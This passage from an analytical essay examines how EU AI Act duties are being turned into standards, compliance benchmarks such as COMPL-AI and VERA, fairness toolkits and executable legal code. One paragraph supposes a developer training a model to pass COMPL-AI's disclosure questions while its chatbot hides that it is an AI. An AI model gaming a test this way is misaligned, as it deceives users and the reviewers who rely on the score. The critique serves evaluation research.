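The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays with both the standards and the national authorities that would supervise providers.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
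|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A delay in drafting technical standards has thus postponed duties under the Act. Legislators decided this openly, so it isn't a fidelity loss, but the postponement gives private standards bodies an influence over the timetable that the Act never formally assigned to them. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if some standards are still missing.

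The postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. Under the Act's grace period, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the duties apply may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that first sells its ranking software to private employers in November 2027 would qualify. Providers update software often, so many will probably lose the exemption before long, but they will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

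The amendment also adds another layer of standards. Makers of products such as medical devices must comply with both the AI Act and the law on their own product, and the Commission must now request standards that help them do both at once. These should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited. Machinery makers may rely on the AI Act's standards until there are standards under the machinery law. This spares companies duplicate tests, but if the first standard gives "effectively" too narrow a meaning, later ones will probably repeat the mistake.

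### Speeding up

In October 2025, with several drafts far behind schedule, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional and temporary measures. According to CEN and CENELEC's update on the decision, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing the drafts would then receive them "for information and final comments". The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

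They also shortened the end of the process. If the public enquiry had a positive result, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

Suppose an equality body points out during the enquiry that the two-step clause doesn't help recruiters who have no time to look at rejections. Under the usual procedure, JTC 21 could change the clause before the vote, but under the faster one it could publish the clause unchanged and start work on the comment afterwards. If the Commission then cited the published version, companies could rely on a clause with a known fault until a new version replaced it.

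CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry stays open to everyone, that they consulted consumer, trade union and other stakeholder organisations about the decision, and that the drafting group only consolidates work done by a much larger committee. The Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard. But refusing would cause another delay, and legislators have already postponed the Act once because standards were late. Reviewers may therefore be tempted to accept a flawed clause and wait for the next edition.

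On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012, and the technology policy group OpenForum Europe welcomed the proposal (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The Commission wants standards to be developed faster and smaller companies to be better represented (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*). These aims can conflict, because a small company with one engineer to spare will find it harder to keep up with a faster committee.

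### Who is in the room

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see who writes the rules. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests.

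Part of the complaint is about what the experts are deciding. Standards bodies are used to questions such as how much weight a ladder must bear, but the AI standards should also protect fundamental rights. Critics such as the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell doubt that technical standards are suited to that. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* observes that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems. An engineer can say how often a recruiter will notice a wrong rejection on a given screen, but engineering gives nobody special authority to decide how many unnoticed rejections disabled applicants should have to put up with.

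The Commission answered that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This is persuasive for much of the work. For example, someone who has maintained system logs will write a better clause on their format. The Commission also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

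That figure doesn't refute the complaint, because "independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies. The complainant wanted consultants to name their clients for this reason. The Commission couldn't check who the clients were, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A head count is also weak evidence of who has time to write. The Commission gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade union confederation €366,000, for their work on all European standards. The Commission itself says such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

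Some of them do hold influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade union confederation leads a task force on inclusiveness. Large companies are therefore not the only participants. Outsiders can't easily learn more, though, because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating organisations, and their code of conduct restricts what experts may reveal about one another.

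### What the Ombudsman could ask for

The legal argument depends on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute about defective stone under a building, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and relied on the Commission's close supervision of how such standards are developed. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because people should have free access to the law.

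The Commission accepts both rulings but argues that the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas and minutes. A standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the Commission says these documents are not part of the law. It adds that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an online shop page, lists EN 18286 for sale as a PDF download.

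This line makes legal sense, but it overlooks a practical reason for reading the minutes. The public enquiry shows outsiders a draft clause but not the alternatives that the experts rejected. The minutes might show, for example, that somebody proposed testing whether recruiters catch wrong rejections and that the group dropped the idea because it was expensive. By the time the clause counts as law, the people who could have objected have missed their best opportunity to do so.

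In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies. The case entry for the European Commission's reply (2026) records a decision on 25 November with no finding of maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission to secure more transparency in how the standards are developed.

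The two results are compatible because the Commission can follow the existing standardisation rules correctly, and those rules can still leave the public with too little information about a process that now affects fundamental rights. The Ombudsman's requests are not binding, so any change depends on the Commission and on what legislators do with the new standardisation regulation.

### When there is no standard

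Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider must comply with the Act even if it doesn't follow a standard or none exists. Article 17 requires it to write down how it will meet any requirement that harmonised standards don't cover, and its technical documentation must describe the solutions it chose. Each provider therefore writes its own interpretation of the law.

Suppose three companies sell ranking software to employers who receive 2,000 applications a week, of which the software rejects 1,800. Each company documents a different meaning of "effective" oversight:

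- The first lets recruiters reverse any rejection but doesn't ask them to look at any.
- The second makes recruiters open every rejected application, which takes 30 hours a week at one minute each.
- The third has them check a random sample of 50 rejections a week.

If 2 per cent of the software's rejections are wrong, 36 people a week lose a chance they should have had. The third company's sample will find one of them on average. The second company's method could find nearly all of them, but its customers have to pay for almost another full-time recruiter. Employers comparing prices will probably prefer the other two products. If no authority objects, consultants will recommend what worked for previous clients, and the recruitment industry may come to accept a button that nobody has to press as effective oversight.

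Such a reading could persist even after a standard fills the gap that produced it. The Commission values harmonised standards partly because they reflect "the state of the art" and a consensus among industry and societal groups. Experts who later write a standard on oversight will look at what companies already do, and some will work for those companies.

A missing standard leads to more outside scrutiny for some types of system. For biometric systems, the Act requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, when the provider can't rely on harmonised standards or an official substitute. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards. Under the July 2026 amendment, they can do so only if their standards, or official substitutes, also cover all the requirements in the part of the Act on risk management, data, oversight and accuracy. EN 18286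 doesn't help meet this condition, because it covers Article 17, which is in a different part. Providers of recruitment software assess themselves with or without a standard, so a missing standard brings no extra check.

A provider's own reading has the weakest legal position. It lacks the presumption of conformity that a standard provides, so an authority can reject it without first rebutting that presumption. Still, it can suit the product better than a general clause, and a careful company may set itself a stricter rule than a committee would have agreed on. But authorities can challenge only what they examine, and companies don't have to publish their technical documentation. According to the amendment, interpretations of the rules may differ across member states without standards and guidance.

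### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write the missing rules itself, as "common specifications". It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't match the request or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Member states vote on the text through a committee.

| Source of the detailed rule | Who writes it | Presumption of conformity | Who can read it |
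|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Experts in CEN and CENELEC | Yes, once cited | Buyers, or anyone who obtains it from the Commission |
| Common specification | Commission, with a vote by member states | Yes | Everyone |
| Commission guidance | Commission | No | Everyone |
| Provider's own reading | Provider | No | Usually only the provider and authorities |

Common specifications would answer several of the critics' objections. Public officials would choose how much oversight is enough, and anyone could read the result without paying. A provider that chose another solution would have to show it was at least equivalent. The Commission would still need technical help, and some of it would probably come from the same companies. It would also have to defend each number politically, which may be one reason it prefers to leave the drafting to others.

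In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, but said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. Guidance is quicker to produce and shows authorities and providers how the Commission reads the Act, but it doesn't offer the legal certainty that the standards were supposed to bring. A provider of recruitment software that wants that certainty on human oversight before 2 December 2027 needs either a cited standard or common specifications from the Commission.

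## Benchmarks, toolkits and templates that pass on earlier choices

A provider that can't wait for a cited standard can already download free software that scores a model against the AI Act, measures the fairness of a hiring tool or drafts a list of legal requirements. This software has no legal force, but its developers had to choose a proxy for each duty, and that choice usually becomes the default. Later users run the software unchanged and get a score or a checklist, often without learning that there was a legal question to answer. The 0.8 pass mark in fairness toolkits spread this way.

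### From one recital to 18 requirements

COMPL-AI is a free suite of benchmarks that scores language models under headings from the AI Act. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI built it and describe their method in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024). They began with six principles, such as transparency and fairness, from Recital 27 in the Act's non-binding preamble. They then collected related duties from the articles and annexes and translated them into 18 technical requirements.

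Twelve of these requirements have benchmarks. The researchers found no adequate way to measure explainability or corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results. Providers fill in forms for two more (a general description and environmental impact), and the last two only summarise other results.

Guldimann and colleagues treat human oversight as a matter for the whole system and derive no requirement for the model from it. That is reasonable because they test models in isolation, but the overall score therefore does not measure the "effective" oversight that Article 14 requires.

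Every benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1. COMPL-AI averages the benchmarks under each requirement, then the requirements under each principle, then the principles. In the 2024 tests of 12 models, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 0.84, and Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B scored lowest, at 0.72.

### Discrimination, measured with incomes and films

Recital 27 refers to avoiding "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law". COMPL-AI turns part of this into a requirement named "absence of discrimination". This wording drops the reference to what the law prohibits, and with it the question of whether a difference is justified, which decides many cases of indirect discrimination. The binding provisions behind the requirement are also narrower than its name. They require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and to document "potentially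 discriminatory impacts", but set no level that a model must reach.

Two benchmarks then stand in for all discrimination. In the first, the model reads a description of a person, taken from 1994 US census data, and decides whether that person earns more than a certain amount. The score combines demographic parity and equalised odds:

score = 1 − (parity gap + odds gap) / 2

The parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model puts in the higher income group. The odds gap is the larger of two such differences, one among people who really are in the higher income group and one among people who really are in the lower group.

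If 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women in the data have high incomes, a model that classifies everyone correctly has an odds gap of 0 but a parity gap of 0.2, so it scores 0.9. A model that puts everyone in the high-income group has no gap of either kind and scores 1. Mistral-7B and Yi-34B both scored 1.00, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo at 0.88. The published results don't show whether those two models treated people fairly or gave nearly everyone the same answer, because COMPL-AI measures accuracy only in its other benchmarks, which test different tasks.

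In the second benchmark, a model recommends 20 films by a given director, first for a neutral user and then for one with a stated characteristic, such as a religion. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number of different films across the two, so lists that share ten films score 10 / 30, or 0.33. COMPL-AI repeats this for 100 directors and eight characteristics, including age, country and occupation, and uses the worst result for each characteristic.

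| Model | Income test | Film test | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

EU law doesn't generally forbid a film service from suggesting different films to a teenager and a pensioner, so this test adds a requirement that is not in the law. A model whose lists vary from one request to the next would also score badly, even if it ignored the user's religion. The test could still reveal stereotyping, but only if someone read the lists.

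The last step averages the two results, which gives Mistral-7B and GPT-4 Turbo almost the same score even though they behaved quite differently. A lender who sees a fairness score of 0.5 learns nothing about whether either model would treat loan applicants lawfully.

### What the averages do

Guldimann and colleagues chose simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But an average lets a good result on one requirement make up for a bad result on another, which the Act doesn't allow. Which model scores higher can also depend on what they average. Yi-34B beats Mixtral-8x7B by 0.75 to 0.74 when they average across principles, but loses by 0.68 to 0.69 across requirements.

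Some COMPL-AI scores hardly measure the models. Every model scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on copyright and 1.00 on privacy. The researchers explain that they had no access to the training data, so they could only check whether models had memorised particular books and email addresses. These two scores make up a fifth of the overall result. Without them, Mistral-7B's result would fall from 0.72 to 0.66. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none offered a watermark that COMPL-AI could test.

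The paper states that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that, until compliance standards exist, nobody can convert its scores into firm conclusions about compliance. It nevertheless concludes that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act, citing the lack of information about training as the main reason.

Descriptions of the tool outside the paper are less cautious. ETH Zurich's *How law-abiding is AI?* calls it a "compliance checker", although the article also mentions requirements that nobody can yet measure reliably. LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* offers it as a free way to evaluate models' compliance with European regulation. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Business Wire's *ETH Zurich INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI Launch the First EU AI Act*, welcomed it more carefully as "a first step" in translating the Act. The OECD's *Catalogue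 of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists it, so people may find the tool without reading the paper.

The developers are now rebuilding the suite. The project's software page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), warns that old and new scores are not comparable, even for the same benchmark. The current list keeps the income and film tests and has harder tests of ability, but it has no tests for privacy, copyright, training data or watermarks. Removing tests that every model passed or failed probably makes comparisons more informative, though the score now covers less of the Act.

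### A bank inherits the tests and adds weights

BNP Paribas, a French bank, has built a dashboard called VERA on top of COMPL-AI's requirements. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers used to run the benchmarks and bring a summary slide to the people who approve a deployment. In one review, somebody asked what a score of 0.50 for disclosing that the system is an AI was based on. To answer, someone had to search a 209-line log for ten of the model's replies.

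VERA's main gauge combines four requirements: 35 per cent for resistance to cyberattack, 25 per cent for toxicity, and 20 per cent each for privacy and robustness. The total is green above 70 and red below 40. Fairness isn't in it. Quériaux and colleagues describe the two limits as "policy choices" and the gauge as a guide for navigation, not a verdict. COMPL-AI's own rule of equal weights would have given a different picture of the four models they tested:

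| Model | VERA's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.0 (orange) | 70.6 (green) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4 (orange) | 71.3 (green) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 (orange) | 71.3 (green) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 (orange) | 65.1 (orange) |

Under VERA's weights, two scores that were the same for all four models make up more than half of each model's total. Robustness was 1.000 because the software fell back on a simpler check, and privacy was 0.728 because the privacy test scans a set of artificial bank documents, not the model. VERA marks the fallback in its detailed table but not on the gauge.

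Ten people answered questions about an evaluation, first from the raw files and then with the dashboard. Their share of correct answers rose from 45 to 70 per cent. However, only three could tell from the dashboard how many benchmarks had been run, while seven could tell from the raw files. The sample is tiny, and nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the managers and compliance staff for whom the bank built VERA. Still, the result fits the design, because grouping tests under a requirement makes it easier to find the score but also to overlook how little evidence supports it.

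### Fairness toolkits

Programmers who want to measure fairness often use AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, or Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. In AI Fairness 360, the programmer marks one group as privileged and another as unprivileged. A function named "disparate impact" divides the unprivileged group's rate of favourable outcomes by the privileged group's. The function has no pass mark, but IBM's online demonstration treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. A programmer in Germany who adopted that range could end up judging a German hiring tool by an American rule of thumb.

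Fairlearn's documentation warns that people often misapply the four-fifths rule. Its main reporting tool has no default metric, so the user must choose one and specify which groups to compare. But ThresholdOptimizer, one of its tools for correcting a model, defaults to demographic parity. It achieves this by applying different cut-off scores to different groups, which Title VII prohibits in job tests.

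### Tools that extract requirements

Other tools produce checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's duties into 11 requirements and attaches checks to each. A check is either a "control", such as confirming that a document or safeguard exists, or a "test" of how the system behaves. Each check applies to data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

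All seven checks for human oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over from the system at any time. A recruitment tool could pass it by having an override button, even if nobody ever used it. Three others concern consent, user preferences and the ability to opt out. These come from the EU's data protection regulation and an auditors' manual, whereas Article 14 is about the people who supervise a system. Buscemi and colleagues say they borrow established procedures from data protection law without extending the Act. But a company that follows the table might build a consent screen, believing that Article 14 requires one. The table does list the source of each check, so a careful reader can see that these three don't come from Article 14.

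TERE4AI uses language models to write requirements for a particular AI system. It proposes facts about the system from its documentation, and a person can correct them. A fixed program then assigns the risk level, and a model drafts requirements from the relevant articles of the EU AI Act. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues ran it in November 2026 on a tool that ranks CVs and another that analyses medical scans, as reported in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026). It produced 250 requirements, and five experts in AI ethics rated a random sample of 37, all from the articles on high-risk systems.

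Most of the experts rated all 37 requirements correct and complete, and 36 specific to the system. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experts were not lawyers and compared each requirement only with the passages it cited, so a missing duty could not lower a score. They also gave almost no scores below 4 out of 5, so the scores could not separate good requirements from mediocre ones. A second language model, used as a judge, matched the majority on correctness every time, but a judge that approved everything would have done the same, since the majority had rated every requirement correct.

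Some provisions give the provider an option, such as testing in real-world conditions, or apply only in certain cases. The tool turned two of these into requirements with the priority "must". The experts had few complaints, but one objected that this created "an obligation not stated". Another gave the same two requirements full marks.

The experts also disagreed about the medical tool's legal category. TERE4AI classed it as high-risk because it predicts body statistics from scans, which the program treated as biometric categorisation. Three experts agreed that it was high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one couldn't tell. Two of the five doubted that the documentation justified applying the biometric rule. All 124 requirements for that system depend on this classification, so a developer who accepts it without checking could do a lot of work to meet requirements that don't apply.

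### What reaches the development team

Small companies often start with an online compliance checker. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them, including COMPL-AI. They ran six invented cases, from workplace emotion recognition to a spam filter, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The checkers covered risk categories fairly consistently, but their coverage of data governance, robustness and cybersecurity was more uneven. Reports often failed to establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which determines the duties that apply, and much of their advice only restated the law. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance". One of these checkers received an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

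*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how an AI start-up, where Jarvers was the governance officer, turned the Act into development tasks. The company's products were not high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare. Jarvers reduced the relevant articles to 14 requirements, and in November 2025 eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes deciding what to do about them. The company then entered these actions as tickets in its project management software. Article 12, on keeping records of a system's operation, became a task to install a logging program.

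The developers welcomed that task because they already wanted logs to investigate customers' complaints. They thought existing practice met some other requirements, including human oversight. But they rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, and said the benefits of documentation were "negligible" beyond compliance. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that teams treat a duty as box-ticking when they think it serves only auditors.

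A template could make this better or worse. The Act provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small companies, but the Commission had not published one eighteen months after the law was passed. The start-up planned to use the form once it appeared. If the form has a box for "oversight measures" but nothing about whether they work, many small companies will probably assume that the law only requires them to describe the measures.

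### Cheap, comparable and easy to game

These tools still have advantages over a company's private reading of the law. A start-up that can spare its developers for only 90 minutes can use one of them, but can't commission a legal analysis of every article. Shared benchmarks let a buyer compare two models under the same conditions. Outsiders can object to the film test only because Guldimann and colleagues published its formula. A consultant's unpublished judgement that a model is "fair" may rest on a worse method, which outsiders couldn't examine.

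The risks grow when a score affects sales or approvals, because developers then have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. COMPL-AI tests disclosure with 74 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model is a human being. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A developer could train a model to answer all 74 questions correctly and sell it in a chatbot that doesn't say it is an AI unless asked. But a product built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored only 0.59, could comply by showing a clear notice at the top of the screen.

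Decimal places make this worse by suggesting a precision that the legal concept lacks. A disclosure score of 0.59 accurately reports the proportion of correct answers, but the Act does not define disclosure in percentages.

### Keeping the legal question in view

A tool's designers can make inherited choices easier to notice, most simply by linking to the law. COMPL-AI cites the articles behind each requirement and marks whether it concerns high-risk systems or general-purpose models, so a user can at least discard what doesn't apply. TERE4AI links every requirement to the wording of the Act and every proposed fact to a line in the documentation. But links don't help a reader who can't tell an option from a duty, as the split over "must" showed. Marking each provision as a duty, an option or a conditional duty would help more.

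Designers can also refuse to supply a default where the law leaves a judgement open. Fairlearn's reporting tool does this for metrics. A hiring toolkit could go further and, before calculating anything, prompt users to specify which country's law applies, which applicants form the comparison group and what might justify a difference. Some users would answer at random, but a later reviewer could at least see from their answers who made the choice.

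The reasons for a tool's settings matter as much as the settings. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, point out that in most contexts nobody has agreed what level of bias or robustness counts as compliance. They want assessors to document how they chose a level each time, so that later standards can draw on the record. VERA does part of this. Its first version had the requirements written into the code, so changing a disputed weight required a new release. The weights now sit in a separate file, and the dashboard records them with each run. But users can't tell from a recorded weight of 35 per cent for cyberattacks why fairness has none. BNP Paribas has released VERA as open source, so the next bank to install it will start with the same weights.

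## Checks that could catch lost meaning

Anyone who inherits another organisation's code or weights needs a way to find out whether they still match the law. Several checks exist, but each one misses faults that another would find. An invented benefit makes this easier to see. Its statute has two paragraphs:

1. A person receives 600 dollars a month, less half of any income above 200 dollars.
2. A parent receives a further 100 dollars for each child in their care.

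The agency that pays the benefit runs this program:

```
payment = 600
if income > 200:
    payment = payment - 0.5 * income
payment = payment + 100 * children_in_care
```

The program's third line deducts half of the person's whole income, but under the statute, only half of the income above 200 dollars should be deducted. Everyone who earns more than 200 dollars therefore loses 100 dollars too much.

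Another fault lies outside these lines of code, in how the agency fills in `children_in_care`. The agency counts the children whom the population register lists at the parent's address. Suppose a father earns 600 dollars a month and his daughter spends half of every week with him, but the register lists her at her mother's address. The program pays him 300 dollars, but if the statute covers shared care, it entitles him to 500.

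### Turning the code back into words

In back-translation, someone who has not seen the statute turns the code into ordinary language, and a lawyer compares the result with the original text. Here the result might be: "A person receives 600 dollars. If they earn more than 200 dollars, half of their income comes off. They receive 100 dollars more for each child in their care." A careful lawyer would notice that "half of their income" differs from "half of any income above 200 dollars", but a hurried one might miss it because the words are nearly the same. Back-translation would not reveal the register fault, because the programmer named the variable after the phrase in the statute and the translator can only repeat the name.

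In 2025, Sileno and Marino automated the round trip in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs* and called it "mirroring". A language model encoded a short scenario about a duty or permission, turned the encoding back into prose, and encoded that prose again. The researchers could then compare the two versions of the text and the two versions of the encoding. They ran 48 simple scenarios through four OpenAI models and two notations, DCPL and ODRL. Both notations describe norms as structured data and had no engine to run them, so nobody could test the encodings by querying them.

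| Model | DCPL: texts | DCPL: encodings | ODRL: texts | ODRL: encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

A score of 1 means a perfect match. The two kinds of score often moved in opposite directions. When GPT-5 mini received the formal description of ODRL but no examples, the score for the match between encodings rose by 0.41 and the score for the match between texts fell by 0.20.

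An encoding can be easy to reproduce because it leaves out part of the rule. If a model encodes "pay 600 dollars unless the person is a student" without the exception, the prose it writes from that encoding will lack the exception too, and encoding that prose will reproduce the first encoding perfectly. Only a comparison with the source text can reveal the omission. Sileno and Marino made that comparison using another language model that scores how close two texts are in meaning. Such scores can stay high even when two sentences differ by a single "not". The experiment was preliminary and didn't measure how many real legal errors the method would catch.

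A translation into code and the translation back can also share a misreading. Suppose a statute requires "biweekly" inspections, meaning two a week, but a model encodes this as one every 14 days. If it then translates the 14 days back into "biweekly", the texts match exactly despite the error. Having a different model or person do the translation back reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

According to COHUBICOL's *RegelSpraak*, the Dutch tax authority designed RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch for tax rules, so that people without technical training can read the same text that the computer executes. This is meant to remove the need to translate code back into ordinary language to check it.

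### Encoding the rule twice

Two teams can independently encode the same statute and then run both programs on the same invented claimants. Where the answers differ, at least one program is wrong or the statute is ambiguous. Comparing answers avoids a weakness of the Copyright Act experiments, which compared the code itself and so counted some harmless differences.

For a childless person earning 600 dollars, the agency's program pays 300 dollars. A program written by a team that read paragraph 1 correctly would pay 400 dollars, so comparing the two results would reveal the income fault. The comparison would miss the register fault because both programs receive the same figure for children in care.

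Agreement between teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because some wording misleads most readers. Suppose each team misreads one provision in ten on average, and each provision has only one plausible misreading. If the mistakes were independent, two teams would both misread about one provision in a hundred. But in a statute of ten provisions, 70 per cent of teams might misread one provision and about 3 per cent might misread each of the other nine. The average is still about one in ten, but two teams would now share a mistake in about one provision in twenty, nearly always the one with the misleading wording.

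Language models make it easy to produce extra encodings. In *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write ten versions of functions for US income tax in 2021. They ran the versions on random taxpayers, treated the most common answer as correct, and ranked each version by how often it gave that answer. They also ranked the versions by how closely the code resembled the previous year's program and the new tax instructions. As in the Catala benchmark, resemblance was a poor measure of correctness. One version that misaligned the tax brackets and double-counted a deduction for blindness scored 0.972 for resemblance, while a correct version scored 0.977.

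Combining the vote with the resemblance score worked better than using either alone, but the accuracy of GPT-4's top-ranked versions still ranged from 43 to 100 per cent, depending on the task. The researchers also gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the previous year's code, which helped GPT-3.5 considerably. If that code contains an error, all ten versions may copy it, and the vote will then favour the error. Both models are now old, but a newer one could also copy the error.

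Running the same encoded rules on a second engine can expose a bug in either engine, but not a misreading of the law, because both engines use the same encoding. Colpaert describes one such check on RegelRecht, a Dutch government project that publishes laws in executable form and has its own engine. Jos De Roo, a colleague of Colpaert, loaded RegelRecht's encoded rules into another engine and ran the project's test scenarios on it.

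### Cases with known answers

Lawyers can write test cases that pair the facts of a case with the answer the law gives, and a program must then produce that answer. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example. Nina Olson, then the US National Taxpayer Advocate, tested tax programs for 2005 with four fictitious taxpayers, some of whom qualified for relief after Hurricane Katrina. Several programs had no question about the hurricane, so its victims would have missed the relief.

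The choice of test cases matters more than their number. In the bankruptcy experiment, one debtor with two kinds of debt would have exposed most of the faulty tools. Decided court cases are useful for testing open-ended provisions because a judge has already supplied the answer, but people mainly litigate unusual disputes. RegelRecht takes many of its scenarios from the explanatory memoranda that accompany Dutch bills, according to its page on code.overheid.nl. These examples carry some of the lawmaker's authority, though a ministry may prefer to illustrate a bill with easy cases.

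A lawyer could test the program on the father's case by entering an income of 600 and one child in care, and expecting 500 dollars. The program returns 400, which reveals the income fault. After the programmer fixes it, the test passes, but the father still receives only 400 dollars in practice. The test misses the register fault because the lawyer typed in a fact that the live system takes from the register. To catch that fault, the test has to start from the register entry.

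### Tests without an answer key

Testers often have to pay an expert to work out the right answer to a test. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking that related inputs give suitably related outputs. For example, a tester may not know how much tax a blind person owes, but under US law it should be no more than an otherwise identical sighted person owes.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 such relations for OpenTaxSolver, a free US tax program. Their tool ran tens of thousands of tests by generating random taxpayers, changing one or more details and comparing the results. The program's 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. Seven relations failed in the 2020 version and six in the 2021 version, although three of the 2020 failures appeared in 33 tests or fewer. In the clearest failure, the 2020 version let married couples above the income limit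 claim a credit for low earners in all of about 18,000 tests.

Failing a check is stronger evidence of an error than passing is of correctness. A program that gave every taxpayer the same refund would satisfy all 16 relations, because none of them requires two results to differ.

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related weakness, that a faulty program can pass an obvious test. In its example, a single person pays 10 per cent tax on the first 11,600 dollars of income and 12 per cent on the next slice, so the tax on 20,000 dollars is 2,168 dollars. A program that wrongly charges 12 per cent on everything gives 2,400 dollars, but it still passes the test that someone who earns more never pays less tax.

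One of the paper's formulas compares the rates of increase over two income ranges and requires them to differ by less than 12 percentage points. The formula is meant to reject a flat tax, but a flat tax passes because its rate is the same over both ranges. The paper's "threshold jump" test is better because it checks that the rate changes between incomes on either side of a bracket boundary, which never happens under a flat tax.

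The researchers built these tests into a system of language-model agents that interpret tax documents, write code and check it. Using the small model GPT-4o mini, the system passed 45 per cent of tests in the worst case, compared with 9 to 15 per cent for the larger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 working alone. The comparison supports dividing the work among agents, but a tax office could not use a program that fails more than half its tests.

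The benefit program passes a test that earning more never increases the payment. It fails a test that an extra dollar of income never reduces the payment by more than 50 cents, because the payment falls by 100.50 dollars when income rises from 200 to 201 dollars. A tester could find the register fault by moving the daughter's registration while leaving her care unchanged, but anyone who thinks of that test has nearly found the fault already. Robodebt's averaging would have failed a similar test that raises a person's wages after they leave the benefit and checks that the amounts due earlier stay the same.

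### What a proof leaves out

A test covers some inputs, while a formal proof covers all of them. Someone writes a specification in logic, and a proof tool checks that the program can never depart from it. If the specification for the benefit contains the correct formula,

payment = 600 − 0.5 × max(0, income − 200) + 100 × children in care,

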